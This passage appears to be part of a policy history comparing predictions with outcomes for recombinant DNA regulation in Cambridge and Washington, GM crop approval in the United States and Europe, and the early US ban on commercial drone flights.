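In 1974 Berg and other scientists published a letter in the journal *Science* asking researchers to postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks. They were most worried about genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and DNA from cancer viruses. *Trust in Science* quotes their warning about infectious DNA "whose biological properties cannot be completely predicted in advance." They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to write guidelines and called for an international conference.

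About 150 scientists attended that conference in February 1975 at Asilomar, California. By then they were mostly discussing how to do the research safely, not whether to do it. They agreed that researchers should plan containment as part of the experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. Lawyers at the meeting also warned them that an escaped organism could bring multimillion-dollar lawsuits.

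NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They ranked laboratories from P1, an ordinary bacteriology lab, to P4, which lets out no untreated air or waste. They also ranked the organisms, because a weakened strain that cannot survive outside the lab provides a second barrier. Riskier experiments required a more secure lab, a weaker organism or both.

At first, the guidelines applied only to research that NIH funded. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, explains that other federal agencies soon agreed to require them for work they funded. But the guidelines were conditions on grants, not law, so a company that took no federal money could ignore them without penalty, though most companies chose to comply.

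### Cambridge writes its own rules

Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge. In February 1976 it advertised a public meeting about the project in the classified section of a local paper. The notice described the project as a renovation and left out the words "recombinant DNA." Few people came. Some of Harvard's own biologists opposed the laboratory, and critics among the scientists invited a city councilor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch the university's internal debate.

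On June 8, 1976, the weekly *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story titled "Biohazards at Harvard." The story claimed that no Harvard official could guarantee the laboratory's safety and that several expected microbes to escape, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. A secretary showed the story to Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had once proposed paving Harvard Yard for parking.

Vellucci called hearings that month. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a history based partly on company records, argues that the hearings turned a question of research policy into one of public health. Vellucci asked why such work belonged in one of the country's most densely populated cities, and what would go down the drains. When he asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if this were happening in his own town, the dean admitted that he would sympathize. This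 change mattered legally because Massachusetts cities had broad powers to stop anything that might injure public health.

That summer the council paused recombinant DNA work in the city and set up a review board of residents. Scheffler gives the pause as three months and Cambridge Day (2026) as six. The board was still working after three months, so the council probably extended the pause. The board's seven members included a physician, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse, and none had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would. In December they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead with more safeguards than NIH required.

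The council voted on February 7, 1977. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci first proposed a complete ban and, when that failed, voted with the other eight members for the board's plan. The ordinance's text dates the vote to February 1977, although some accounts date the ordinance to 1976, the year of the hearings.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies, and added further requirements. Institutions had to write a safety manual, train all laboratory staff, and include an outside community member on their safety committees. They also had to test new organisms for antibiotic resistance, try to find out whether laboratory bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses. The city banned any experiment that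 NIH considered too risky to do in a P3 lab with an NIH-certified weakened strain (the "EK2" grade). A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee could inspect laboratories, and violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure.

The ordinance also required the city committee's approval for any level of containment lower than NIH's June 1976 guidelines required, so NIH could not loosen the rules in Cambridge on its own.

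### The federal bills of 1977 and 1978

At first, in the spring of 1977, many researchers urged Congress to pass uniform national rules because Cambridge and other university towns had begun to write different ones, according to Fields in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*. Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist, made an early version of the patchwork argument in a letter to Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat. If every locality reopened the debate, Lederberg (1977) wrote, investigators would "have no way of knowing what they must do." As a compromise, he proposed that federal law preempt local rules on dangers to the whole country, while communities could still act on burdens that fell specially on them. Under that division, the risk of an epidemic would be a federal matter, and the condition of the sewer outside a laboratory would presumably be a local one.

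Kennedy's bill would have created an eleven-member commission to license and inspect all recombinant DNA laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000. Representative Paul Rogers, a Florida Democrat, introduced the *Recombinant DNA Act* (1977) in the House on June 20. It would have given the job to the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, who would have worked through local committees.

Both bills limited local power without abolishing it. Kennedy's would have let a state or city ask the commission to waive a federal rule if its own rule was at least as strict, according to *DNA and the Congressional Prerogatives* (English, 1978). Rogers's set a harder test. *The Recombinant DNA Act* (Zimmerman, 1978), a memo by a member of Rogers's staff, explains that a local rule would have to be stricter than the federal one and also necessary to protect health or the environment. Cambridge could have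 kept all its additions if the federal rules had only set a floor, but Rogers's test would have required it to justify each one, so his bill was closer to a ceiling with an exception.

By August 1977 scientific societies were fighting Kennedy's bill. Fields reports that more than two dozen groups had agreed on principles that the House bill mostly met. The groups objected that Kennedy's commission would be a costly new bureaucracy with a majority of non-biologists. One university lobbyist hoped the Senate would set the bill aside to "fester awhile." Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* framed the dispute as innovation versus regulation by contrasting the successful transfer of a rat insulin gene into bacteria with the inspectors and fines that Kennedy wanted.

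Some of the scientists who had first raised the alarm had also changed their minds. Sullivan reports in *Legislative the Laboratories*, a 1977 news article, that new findings had convinced them the work could be safe, and that they were now trying to stop the strictest provisions. They also feared Congress would let states and cities go further or ban the research. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill, citing new work by Cohen that cast doubt on whether gene splicing produced truly novel organisms. He proposed extending the NIH guidelines to everyone for a year while a commission studied the question.

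In 1978 Rogers and Representative Harley Staggers, a West Virginia Democrat, tried a simpler bill that would have applied the NIH safety rules to all laboratories for two years. It kept the preemption test almost unchanged but dropped the exceptions that earlier bills had included in their definition of recombinant DNA. Zimmerman explains that this was partly because states and cities could have regulated anything the definition left out. Under the new bill, the preemption clause would have covered even the types of experiments that federal officials exempted from the guidelines. Federal officials could therefore have relaxed their own rules while making it harder for cities to keep theirs.

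The universities lobbied hard for the preemption clause. Chira reports in *Playing to Win* that Harvard hired a lobbyist, drafted its own bill, and helped form a group of universities called "Friends of DNA." One congressional aide called the House bill "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form." Environmental groups, including Friends of the Earth, opposed preemption. In March, a House committee approved the bill with the clause, but the Senate version did not include it, Chira reported the next day. An amendment later softened the House language, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*.

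Neither Kennedy's 1977 bill nor the 1978 House bill reached a floor vote. Zimmerman blames the failure of the 1977 bills on a flood of amendments about procedural details, and perhaps on "sheer inertia." The disagreement over preemption and the growing belief that the research was safe probably also contributed. A 1980 bill requiring companies to notify the government of their work also failed. Cities therefore remained free to regulate. In the mid-1980s, Massachusetts's highest court strengthened their position when it held, in a case about toxic chemicals, that federal law did not preempt stricter local health rules.

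### Did research and companies leave?

On the night of the Cambridge vote, Ackermann warned that the city could not stop the research. She predicted that if scientists could not do it in their laboratories, they would do it "in their basements in Belmont," a nearby suburb.

Some research did move to other laboratories. Until Harvard finished its P3 laboratory, its biologists had to borrow space at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, or farther away. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert feared that the city's rules would delay him and took important gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, a biological warfare laboratory in Britain. David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize winner at MIT, complained that Cambridge forbade experiments that NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. The city's health commissioner acknowledged that many biologists felt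 severely handicapped.

Opponents of the rules were therefore right to predict delays, but it is hard to say how much harm the delays did. The California company Genentech won the race to clone insulin with an artificial version of the gene, and Yi considers safety concerns one of several influences on the outcome. Cambridge's ordinance may have slowed the city's scientists, but nobody can say whether they would have won without it.

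Early California companies chose their locations partly to avoid regulation. Genentech settled in industrial South San Francisco because it feared people in other communities would demand rules. Cetus, based in Berkeley, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighboring Emeryville. When Emeryville then passed its own rules, Cetus stayed and hoped the city would not enforce them. But these companies moved only short distances and remained near the same universities.

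Biogen, which scientists from Europe, Harvard and MIT had founded in 1978, made the opposite choice. The company was based in Switzerland and wanted an American laboratory. One investor warned that the Cambridge committee would limit its work, and Biogen told the city that it could easily go elsewhere. But in internal documents quoted by Scheffler, the company's American scientific advisers considered being close to MIT or Harvard "of key importance." Biogen's vice president of finance had found no suitable site in neighboring Somerville, and officials in Malden had raised concerns about the work. He wrote that Cambridge's rules were stricter but the battle there was over, while "there is uncertainty in surrounding communities." These documents are better evidence than a press release because Biogen had no reason to flatter the city in private.

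Biogen even helped bring the rules back. In 1980 its letter to the city revealed that Cambridge had accidentally repealed them two years earlier. The city revived its committee, which worked with the company on a new version that would also cover manufacturing. The old ordinance was designed for research, which usually involved less than ten liters of culture, and a pilot factory would need at least ten times as much.

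The council passed the amendments in April 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci opposed. The Harvard Crimson reported that the amendments allowed large-scale work under the NIH guidelines but required annual inspections, health and safety checks for employees, and advance warning of riskier research. Companies and universities also had to share the cost of a professional enforcement staff. Biogen accepted these terms but rejected an annual review of its permit, because it would have allowed the city to shut a facility that had cost millions to build. The council agreed to an annual inspection instead.

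The Genetics Institute, which another Harvard scientist had founded, first tried cities that had no rules. In January 1981 about 200 Somerville residents came to a meeting on its proposed laboratory, and many were not reassured. The city's aldermen would not issue a permit and seemed ready to consider a ban, so the company gave up on the site. In Boston, residents near its next site were already fighting a hospital power plant, and the company waited while the city wrote rules much like Cambridge's. It opened a laboratory in Boston, but the site had no room for manufacturing, and in 1982 the company moved to Cambridge.

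By then, Cambridge's leaders had also changed their attitude. The city was losing factories, and a new state limit on property taxes made commercial development more attractive. The head of the Genetics Institute recalled that Vellucci told him privately, "I'm going to roast you," but said not to worry because he wanted the company there. *From Controversy to Cure* quotes Vellucci saying at Biogen's opening that he had "no fear of recombinant DNA as long as it paid taxes."

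Other Massachusetts communities copied the Cambridge rules, eventually at the industry's request. By 2024, about 90 communities in Greater Boston had recombinant DNA rules. In a 1990 survey, two-thirds of companies worried that local rules would be an obstacle. The Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, a trade group, complained of a patchwork of rules, but it encouraged towns to adopt a model ordinance based largely on Cambridge's. In 2009 it began ranking towns from "bronze" to "platinum" for their readiness to host biotechnology, and adopting a Cambridge-style ordinance was the clearest way to earn a top ranking.

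Companies wanted local rules anyway, partly because of their lenders. A laboratory could cost four times as much as ordinary office space and was hard to convert to another use. Venture investors preferred to pay for scientists, so companies needed construction loans from banks. A bank could lose heavily if neighbors blocked a half-finished building, and lenders asked the Cambridge committee for proof that it had approved a company. In MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), Scheffler says such lenders care about "factory permits and access to sewers 10 years from now."

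*Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) goes further and credits the ordinance with creating a business-friendly environment that "anchored the industry" in Cambridge. The obvious alternative explanation is the presence of Harvard and MIT. Their professors founded several of the companies, and Biogen's own documents put closeness to the universities first. The Genetics Institute wanted to be within 15 minutes of Harvard by public transportation. The Metropole's *David Clem* (2023) describes a wider shift in which knowledge businesses came to value urban locations near universities and one another. California's industry also grew up near major universities, with lighter rules.

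The universities explain why companies wanted to be in the area, but not why the Genetics Institute failed to get a permit in Somerville, which was also close to Harvard. Comparing Somerville with Cambridge is the closest thing here to a natural experiment, though it involves only one company. It suggests that unsettled rules kept companies away more than strict ones did, but it doesn't show that Cambridge did better than it would have without the controversy. The fight in Cambridge had also helped make neighboring cities nervous, so the ordinance may have solved a problem that the fight had partly created.

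The prediction that strict local rules drive industry away is *not borne out* in Cambridge, where about 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits. The narrower claim that local rules delay some research or push it elsewhere is *borne out*. Whether the ordinance kept the industry there is *undecidable*, because we can't observe how Cambridge, with the same universities, would have developed without it.

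A national rule might have given companies the same certainty with less trouble, as Lederberg and the universities hoped, but companies would still have needed local approval for zoning and sewers. The NIH guidelines covered safety inside laboratories and did not cover where in a city to put them.

### Did the feared epidemics occur?

Supporters of strict rules feared disease above all. English thought dangerous organisms would likely escape in significant numbers eventually, and noted that nobody could call them back. Vellucci imagined something crawling out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein."

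No known public health crisis has resulted from recombinant DNA research in Cambridge or anywhere else, according to Cambridge Day. A National Academies book quotes a scientist who estimated that researchers had already done between 100,000 and a million experiments without "a sniffle." The prediction of epidemics has not come true, which could mean either that the danger was small from the start or that containment worked.

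Containment was far from complete. Roy Curtiss, a member of the NIH committee that drafted the guidelines, had guessed in 1976 that 1,000 investigators would let about 30 billion altered microbes or viruses escape from P1 laboratories in a year, and about 30,000 even from P3 laboratories. Some researchers also broke the rules. English quotes a writer who spent 95 days in one laboratory and found that half the researchers followed the guidelines carefully while others seemed to care little. When asked what level of containment his experiment required, a visiting student there answered, "Damned if I know." At the University of California, San Francisco, researchers used a biological component before NIH had certified it. These violations partly bear out the prediction that scientists would fail to police themselves, although scientists had also started the 1974 pause on their own.

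In June 1982 a technician at Biogen poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The company said the bacteria were not dangerous, but its president took water samples from nearby sewers.

Research suggested that such escapes might be harmless. To injure someone, escaped bacteria would have to survive competition with wild ones, get into the person's mouth, reach the bowel alive, and multiply or pass their new genes to other bacteria there. The genes would then have to make enough of a harmful substance. By 1977, according to Harlyn Halvorson, a biologist who lobbied against Kennedy's bill, four years of experiments had shown that adding DNA either left bacteria as harmful as before or made them less so. Halvorson had a stake in that conclusion, but Curtiss reached a similar one reluctantly. He wrote to NIH that putting foreign DNA into certain hosts posed "no danger whatsoever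 to any human being," except in very special circumstances.

NIH loosened its guidelines in stages, which provides a better test. A 1978 revision set up a regular procedure for changing them, with public notice before each decision, and added non-biologists to the advisory committee. In January 1980 NIH lowered the containment required for much of the work with *E. coli* K-12, a weakened laboratory strain used in about 80 percent of studies. In July 1981 it exempted research with that strain from the guidelines. If containment had been preventing outbreaks, some should have appeared after NIH relaxed it for the most common experiments. None did, so the fear seems to have been mistaken for ordinary work with K-12.

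That conclusion doesn't extend to every experiment. Baltimore and a colleague proposed in 1981 to make the guidelines voluntary, but in February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and still required advance review of certain experiments. Cambridge had banned the riskiest category in 1977. For the experiments that stayed under tight control, such as some involving toxin genes, the lack of accidents is what one would expect if the danger was real and the precautions worked, so it is impossible to tell whether those precautions prevented any harm. Engineered crops raised a different problem, because farmers would plant them outdoors on purpose.

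## Genetically modified crops: approval in the United States and in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have added or altered in the laboratory. Two kinds have dominated since large-scale planting began in 1996. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate (sold as Roundup), so a farmer can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Insect-resistant crops make a protein from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt, that poisons certain caterpillars and beetles. American regulators have cleared more than a hundred GM plants for farming. European farmers grow one, a Bt maize that the European Union (EU) approved in 1998, and most of it is in Spain.

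### How a crop gets approved

In 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided oversight among existing agencies instead of creating a new one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026), the Department of Agriculture (USDA) checks whether a plant could harm other plants, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates any pesticide the plant makes, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees food and feed through a voluntary consultation. In principle, the agencies judge the product regardless of how it was made.

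In practice, the method used to modify a plant can determine whether USDA regulates it. USDA's power comes from laws against plant pests, so its rules cover a GM plant if it contains genetic material from a pest or if officials think the plant itself may be a pest. Many early GM crops fell under these rules because scientists had used a plant-infecting bacterium to insert the new genes. In 2011 USDA concluded that it had no authority over a herbicide-tolerant lawn grass from the company Scotts, which had inserted the genes with a gene gun and used no pest DNA.

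In European law, whether an organism needs approval depends on how it was made. Under a 1990 directive and its 2001 replacement, a developer needs approval for any organism whose genes were altered in a way that does not occur naturally, whatever the result. The European Food Safety Authority now assesses the risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then drafts a decision, and the member governments vote on it. They rarely reach the required majority for or against, so the Commission usually decides.

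Both the United States and the European Union reviewed a Bt maize known as 1507. Its developers, Pioneer and a Dow subsidiary, petitioned USDA in May 2000, and the agency lifted its controls in June 2001. EPA and FDA finished their reviews at about the same time, and American farmers were planting the maize by 2003. The companies applied to grow it in Europe in 2001. The EU's food safety authority issued a favorable opinion in 2005 and several more later. In 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to move the application forward. The next year, 19 of the 28 member governments opposed approval. That was too few to reject it under the weighted voting rules, but the Commission still did not issue a permit for cultivation. It had already allowed imports of the maize for feed in 2005 and for food in 2006.

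American approval isn't automatic either. According to a USDA notice in the Federal Register (2026), the developer has the burden of showing that a plant poses no pest risk, which makes the American process a permission system in Thierer's sense. *Trends in Approval Times for Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States and the European Union* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2017) found that approval took longer on average in the United States (2,467 days from 1998 to 2015) than in the EU (1,763 days from 1996 to 2015). But the American figure includes years of field trials, and most of the European approvals were only for imports.

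*Compliance costs for regulatory approval of new biotech crops* (Kalaitzandonakes, Alston and Bradford, 2007) estimated that companies spent roughly $7 million to $15 million getting an insect-resistant maize approved in ten major markets. Europe's or America's share of this cost is hard to separate because a company whose customers export grain also needs approval from the importing countries, and often uses the same safety studies for several governments.

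### Europe's halt, 1998 to 2004

Europe approved several GM crops in the 1990s before political opposition grew. In March 1996 the British government acknowledged that mad cow disease had probably infected people, after years of official assurances that beef was safe. Unlabeled shipments of American soybeans that included GM varieties arrived that autumn. The EU approved no new GM plant between October 1998 and May 2004, although no statute imposed a halt. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labeling and tracing GM products, and the Commission stopped pressing for approvals. Once those rules were in place, the Commission ended the halt by allowing imports of a Bt sweet corn.

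The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 a panel ruled that the EU had maintained a de facto moratorium on approvals from June 1999 to August 2003, causing "undue delay." It also found that six EU countries had banned GM products that the EU had already approved, without an adequate risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether a government may require approval before sale, and the EU kept its approval system.

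In 2015 the EU began letting each member country ban the growing of a GM crop even after EU approval. Seventeen countries opted out for their whole territory. National governments still could not ban the sale of approved GM products.

### Yields, pesticides and hunger

Monsanto, the American company behind the best-selling herbicide-tolerant crops, ran advertisements in Europe in 1998 that read, "Worrying about starving future generations won't feed them. Food biotechnology will." Developers also promised higher yields and less pesticide. Opponents predicted illness, weeds that herbicides could no longer kill, contamination of ordinary crops, and corporate control of seed.

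*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim 2014), the best-known check on the developers' promises, pooled 147 studies based on farm surveys and field trials of soybeans, maize and cotton. On average, GM crops raised yields by 22 percent and farmers' profits by 68 percent, and cut pesticide use by 37 percent. Yields rose by about 25 percent with insect-resistant crops but only about 9 percent with herbicide-tolerant ones, and gains were larger in developing countries. Some of the surveys may overstate the effect, because farmers who try new seed first are often better farmers to begin with.

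National figures were less impressive. The US National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) found no sign that American yields had risen faster after GM crops arrived than before. *Heterogeneous Yield Impacts from Adoption of Genetically Engineered Corn and the Importance of Controlling for Weather*, by Lusk, Tack and Hendricks, later explained part of the discrepancy. It used data from about 800 US counties from 1980 to 2015 and found that GM maize had raised yields above the trend, though the gain showed up only after accounting for changes in the weather. The gain varied with the soil, perhaps because some soils have more insects. The promise of higher yields is *partly borne out*, since farmers with serious insect problems gained a lot and others gained little.

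The promise of less pesticide is also only *partly borne out*, since it held for one of the two products. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* reports an average fall of 41.7 percent in insecticide use on Bt crops. *Genetically engineered crops and pesticide use in U.S. maize and soybeans* (Perry, Ciliberto, Hennessy and Moschini, 2016) compared thousands of American farmers from 1998 to 2011. Those who grew Bt maize used 11 percent less insecticide than those who did not, while those who grew glyphosate-tolerant soybeans used 28 percent more herbicide. The gap in herbicide use widened as weeds adapted. Weight is a poor measure of harm, since glyphosate is less toxic than several of the chemicals it replaced, but the promise was to use less pesticide.

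The effect of GM crops on food security is harder to assess. Brookes (2026), in *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024*, estimates that they added 459 million tonnes of soybeans and 817 million tonnes of maize to world output and raised farm incomes by $384.9 billion, a little over half of it in developing countries. Brookes works at a consultancy, PG Economics, and calculates these totals largely by applying yield and cost effects from other studies to the area planted, so any errors in those effects also affect the totals. Much of the maize and soybeans is also used for animal feed and fuel. Better evidence comes from a survey of cotton-growing households in India by Qaim and Kouser (2013), *Genetically Modified Crops and Food Security*, which found that those growing Bt cotton earned more and ate better.

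Golden Rice, which scientists designed for the poor and which contains a source of vitamin A, has done much less. In July 2000 the cover of *Time* featured it with the words "This rice could save a million kids a year." The Philippines did not approve it for farming until 2021, and a court there stopped it in 2024. Its supporters blame regulation and activists for the delay, but early versions contained too little of the nutrient, and breeders struggled to get good yields. The claim that GM crops would reduce hunger is *partly borne out*, mainly because they raised farmers' incomes.

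### Weeds, illness, contamination and seed

*Biotechnology's Bitter Harvest* (1990), by a group of environmental and farm organizations, warned that herbicide-tolerant crops would deepen farmers' dependence on herbicides. *Perspectives on Glyphosate Resistance* (1997), by Bradshaw and colleagues at Monsanto, argued that weeds were unlikely to evolve resistance to glyphosate, partly because engineering resistance into crops had been so difficult.

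By then, glyphosate-resistant ryegrass had already appeared in Australia, where farmers had sprayed the herbicide for years without GM crops. In 2000 resistant horseweed appeared in GM soybean fields in Delaware, and the International Herbicide-Resistant Weed Database now lists more than 50 resistant species worldwide. Companies responded with crops that tolerate an older herbicide, dicamba. Dicamba drifts, and the University of Missouri estimated that it damaged about 3.6 million acres of other farmers' soybeans in 2017. The prediction of resistant weeds is *borne out*, although the main cause was repeated use of one chemical rather than the spread of engineered genes into wild plants, which some opponents had feared.

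Insects can evolve resistance too, and in their case regulators acted early. EPA required farmers who planted Bt crops to keep a "refuge" of ordinary plants nearby, so that susceptible insects would survive and breed with any resistant ones. There was no equivalent requirement for glyphosate. Arizona's cotton growers planted refuges, and the pink bollworm stayed susceptible. In India, where few farmers planted them, the same insect became resistant within about a decade. The two places differ in other ways, and some American pests have become resistant despite the refuges. Still, the comparison suggests that the refuge rule helped keep Bt crops effective, though it reduced farmers' yields somewhat each year.

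Of the predictions about GM crops, the prediction that they would make people ill has the least support. The National Academies committee compared disease rates in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with rates in Britain and western Europe, where they rarely had. It found no differences in cancer, obesity, diabetes or several other conditions attributable to GM food. This comparison could miss a rare or slow effect. Comparing individuals would be more precise, but few Americans knew which of their foods were genetically modified, because packages carried no national GM label until after Congress preempted Vermont's labeling law in 2016.

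Animal studies support the same conclusion. In 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues reported tumors in rats fed a herbicide-tolerant maize. The journal retracted the paper the next year because the groups of rats were too small to support a conclusion. An EU-funded team later fed the same kind of maize to rats for two years and found no harm. The claim that approved GM foods would make people ill is *not borne out*. The safety of glyphosate itself is a separate dispute, since farmers also spray it where they grow no GM crops. The World Health Organization's cancer agency called it probably carcinogenic in 2015, but EPA did not.

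GM crops soon turned up where they had not been approved. EPA had approved StarLink, a Bt maize, only for animal feed and industrial use because it could not rule out that its Bt protein caused allergies. Farmers planted it on less than half a percent of American maize land. In September 2000 activists announced that tests had found it in taco shells, and companies recalled some 300 products. Of 51 people who reported feeling ill, 28 had symptoms that could have been allergic, but blood tests by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found no sign that StarLink's protein was responsible. Carter and Smith (2007), in *Estimating the Market Effect of a Food Scare*, calculated that the episode still lowered maize prices by nearly 7 percent for at least a year. In 2006 an unapproved GM rice got into the American harvest, and its developer, Bayer, later agreed to pay farmers up to $750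 million.

The StarLink case only partly supports each side. When regulators split the approval, they assumed that farmers, grain elevators and mills would keep two identical-looking kinds of maize apart, and they didn't. The prediction of contamination was therefore correct, but the contamination harmed farmers' sales and not, as far as anyone can tell, people's health.

Opponents also predicted that corporations would control seed, and that prediction is *borne out*. *Concentration and Competition in U.S. Agribusiness* (2023), a report by USDA economists, found that two companies, Bayer and Corteva, sold more than half of American maize, soybean and cotton seed in 2018–20. Between 1990 and 2020 the price of seed for mainly GM crops rose by 463 percent, while crop prices rose by 56 percent. Patents let the companies forbid farmers to replant what they harvest, and the Supreme Court unanimously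 upheld that power in *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013). Gene technology is not the only cause. Farmers already bought new hybrid maize seed every year before GM crops, and an approval process that costs millions of dollars keeps small breeders out, so opponents who demanded more testing may have strengthened the companies they distrusted.

### Did strict approval cost Europe its lead?

Europe had at least a share of the early lead in plant genetic engineering. Scientists in Ghent, Belgium, were among the first to put foreign genes into plants, and a company there, Plant Genetic Systems, engineered some of the first insect-resistant plants.

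A 2003 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that applications for GM field trials in the EU had fallen by 76 percent since 1998. American authorities were approving about a thousand trials a year at the time. In 2004 the Swiss company Syngenta announced that it would move its crop biotechnology research from England to North Carolina. Germany's BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to the same state in 2012, and Monsanto withdrew most of its applications to grow new crops in Europe in 2013. These decisions are much better evidence than threats to leave, because the companies carried them out.

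The approval system was only one reason the companies left. BASF said that most European consumers, farmers and politicians did not accept the technology. Supermarkets had begun removing GM ingredients in the late 1990s, and faster approval would not have brought them back. European companies also kept a large part of the business through acquisitions, such as the German company Bayer's takeover of Monsanto in 2018. The claim that Europe lost its lead because of strict approval is *partly borne out*. Research and field trials moved away, but there is no way to separate the effect of the law from that of the public hostility behind it.

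Europe still used GM crops, as imported animal feed. In the mid-2010s its livestock farms used the equivalent of about 36 million tonnes of soybeans a year, and Europe grew less than 2 million. Most of the rest came from countries where nearly all soybeans are GM. Europe's strict rules on growing GM crops therefore moved much of the farming abroad, along with its resistant weeds, while Europeans kept eating meat from animals fed on those crops.

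### Gene editing reopens the question

Newer tools such as CRISPR can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without leaving behind a gene from another species. Breeders have long used radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, and European law exempts the resulting plants from GM approval. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made with the newer, more precise methods were not exempt. A plant with a single mutation made by CRISPR therefore needed years of review, while a plant with the same mutation and thousands of others caused by radiation needed no GM approval.

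The EU changed this on June 17, 2026, with a law on "new genomic techniques." As the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) explains, the law sorts the plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials verify this, the plant is exempt from GM law. Seed bags need a label, but food does not, and organic farmers are not allowed to use the seed. All other plants fall into category 2 and need a risk assessment, authorization and labels, and governments can still ban their cultivation. Plants that tolerate herbicides or make insecticides can never be in category 1, however small the genetic change. These two traits have the longest record, and excluding them at least fits the experience with weeds.

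The vote revived the old arguments. *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (European Parliament, 2026) quotes Jessica Polfjärd, the Swedish member who steered the law through Parliament, as saying that "we have chosen innovation, competitiveness, and food security." Critics quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) responded that Parliament had "failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders." Neither claim can be tested yet, because the law, which entered into force on July 16, 2026, applies only from July 17, 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then, gene-edited plants remain under the old GM rules.

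American policy has moved in the opposite direction, at least for now. In 2020 USDA adopted the SECURE rule, which exempted some GM plants that conventional breeding could have produced and gave others a quicker review. The Congressional Research Service reports that reviews took about 41 days on average. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that most GM and gene-edited plants would "escape any oversight." On December 2, 2024, a federal court in California struck down the rule. The judge found, among other errors, that USDA had not dealt with conflicting scientific evidence about the exemption, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*. At least 99 plants that USDA had already exempted kept their status. The court did not find that any of the plants were dangerous.

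USDA returned to its older rules, under which developers file a petition for each new "transformation event," meaning each separate insertion of genes, even if USDA has already cleared a nearly identical plant. *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that Pioneer was using this process for another insect-resistant maize in November 2026. In May of that year, USDA had asked the public whether it should treat GM organisms differently from conventional ones at all, stating that decades of reviews had revealed no distinct set of risks. In June it sent the White House an interim rule that would exempt plants like those it has already cleared, according to *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). It had apparently not published that rule by early December.

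Britain may provide the cleanest comparison. The *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) from Defra, the British farm ministry, describes an English law that treats "precision bred" plants much as the EU will treat category 1. Shops in Scotland and Wales may sell these plants, but farmers there may not grow them. If English plant breeders and farmers do better than those in Scotland and Wales over the next few years, the difference in law will be one of the more likely reasons.

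## Drones: a general ban on commercial flight, then exemptions and a rule

From 2007 to 2014, American companies had almost no way to get permission to fly small drones commercially. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, treated commercial drone flights as forbidden unless it had approved them. The drone industry predicted that the delay in allowing these flights would cost the country jobs and billions of dollars, while pilots feared collisions and privacy groups feared spying.

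### From the ban to Part 107

In February 2007 the FAA announced that nobody could fly an unmanned aircraft without specific authority, except hobbyists, who could keep following a 1981 advisory on model airplanes. A hobbyist could therefore photograph a wheat field, but anyone the farmer paid to take the same picture with the same drone was breaking the rules.

The ban's legal basis was uncertain. The FAA tried to fine Raphael Pirker $10,000 for a paid flight over the University of Virginia in 2011. An administrative judge threw out the fine in March 2014 because the agency had never issued a binding rule for drones. The National Transportation Safety Board reversed that decision in November, holding that a drone is an aircraft and that the ordinary rule against reckless flying applied to it. Pirker settled for $1,100.

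Congress had already ordered the FAA, in the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012, to integrate civil drones into the national airspace by September 30, 2015. The act also let the government approve particular drones before the general rules were ready, and barred the FAA from making new rules for model aircraft. The FAA granted the first exemptions to six film and television companies in September 2014. Each applicant had to explain how it would fly safely, and its drone pilots had to hold a license for crewed aircraft. The FAA granted more than 5,000 of these exemptions before the general rule, Part 107, took effect on August 29, 2016, eleven months after Congress's deadline.

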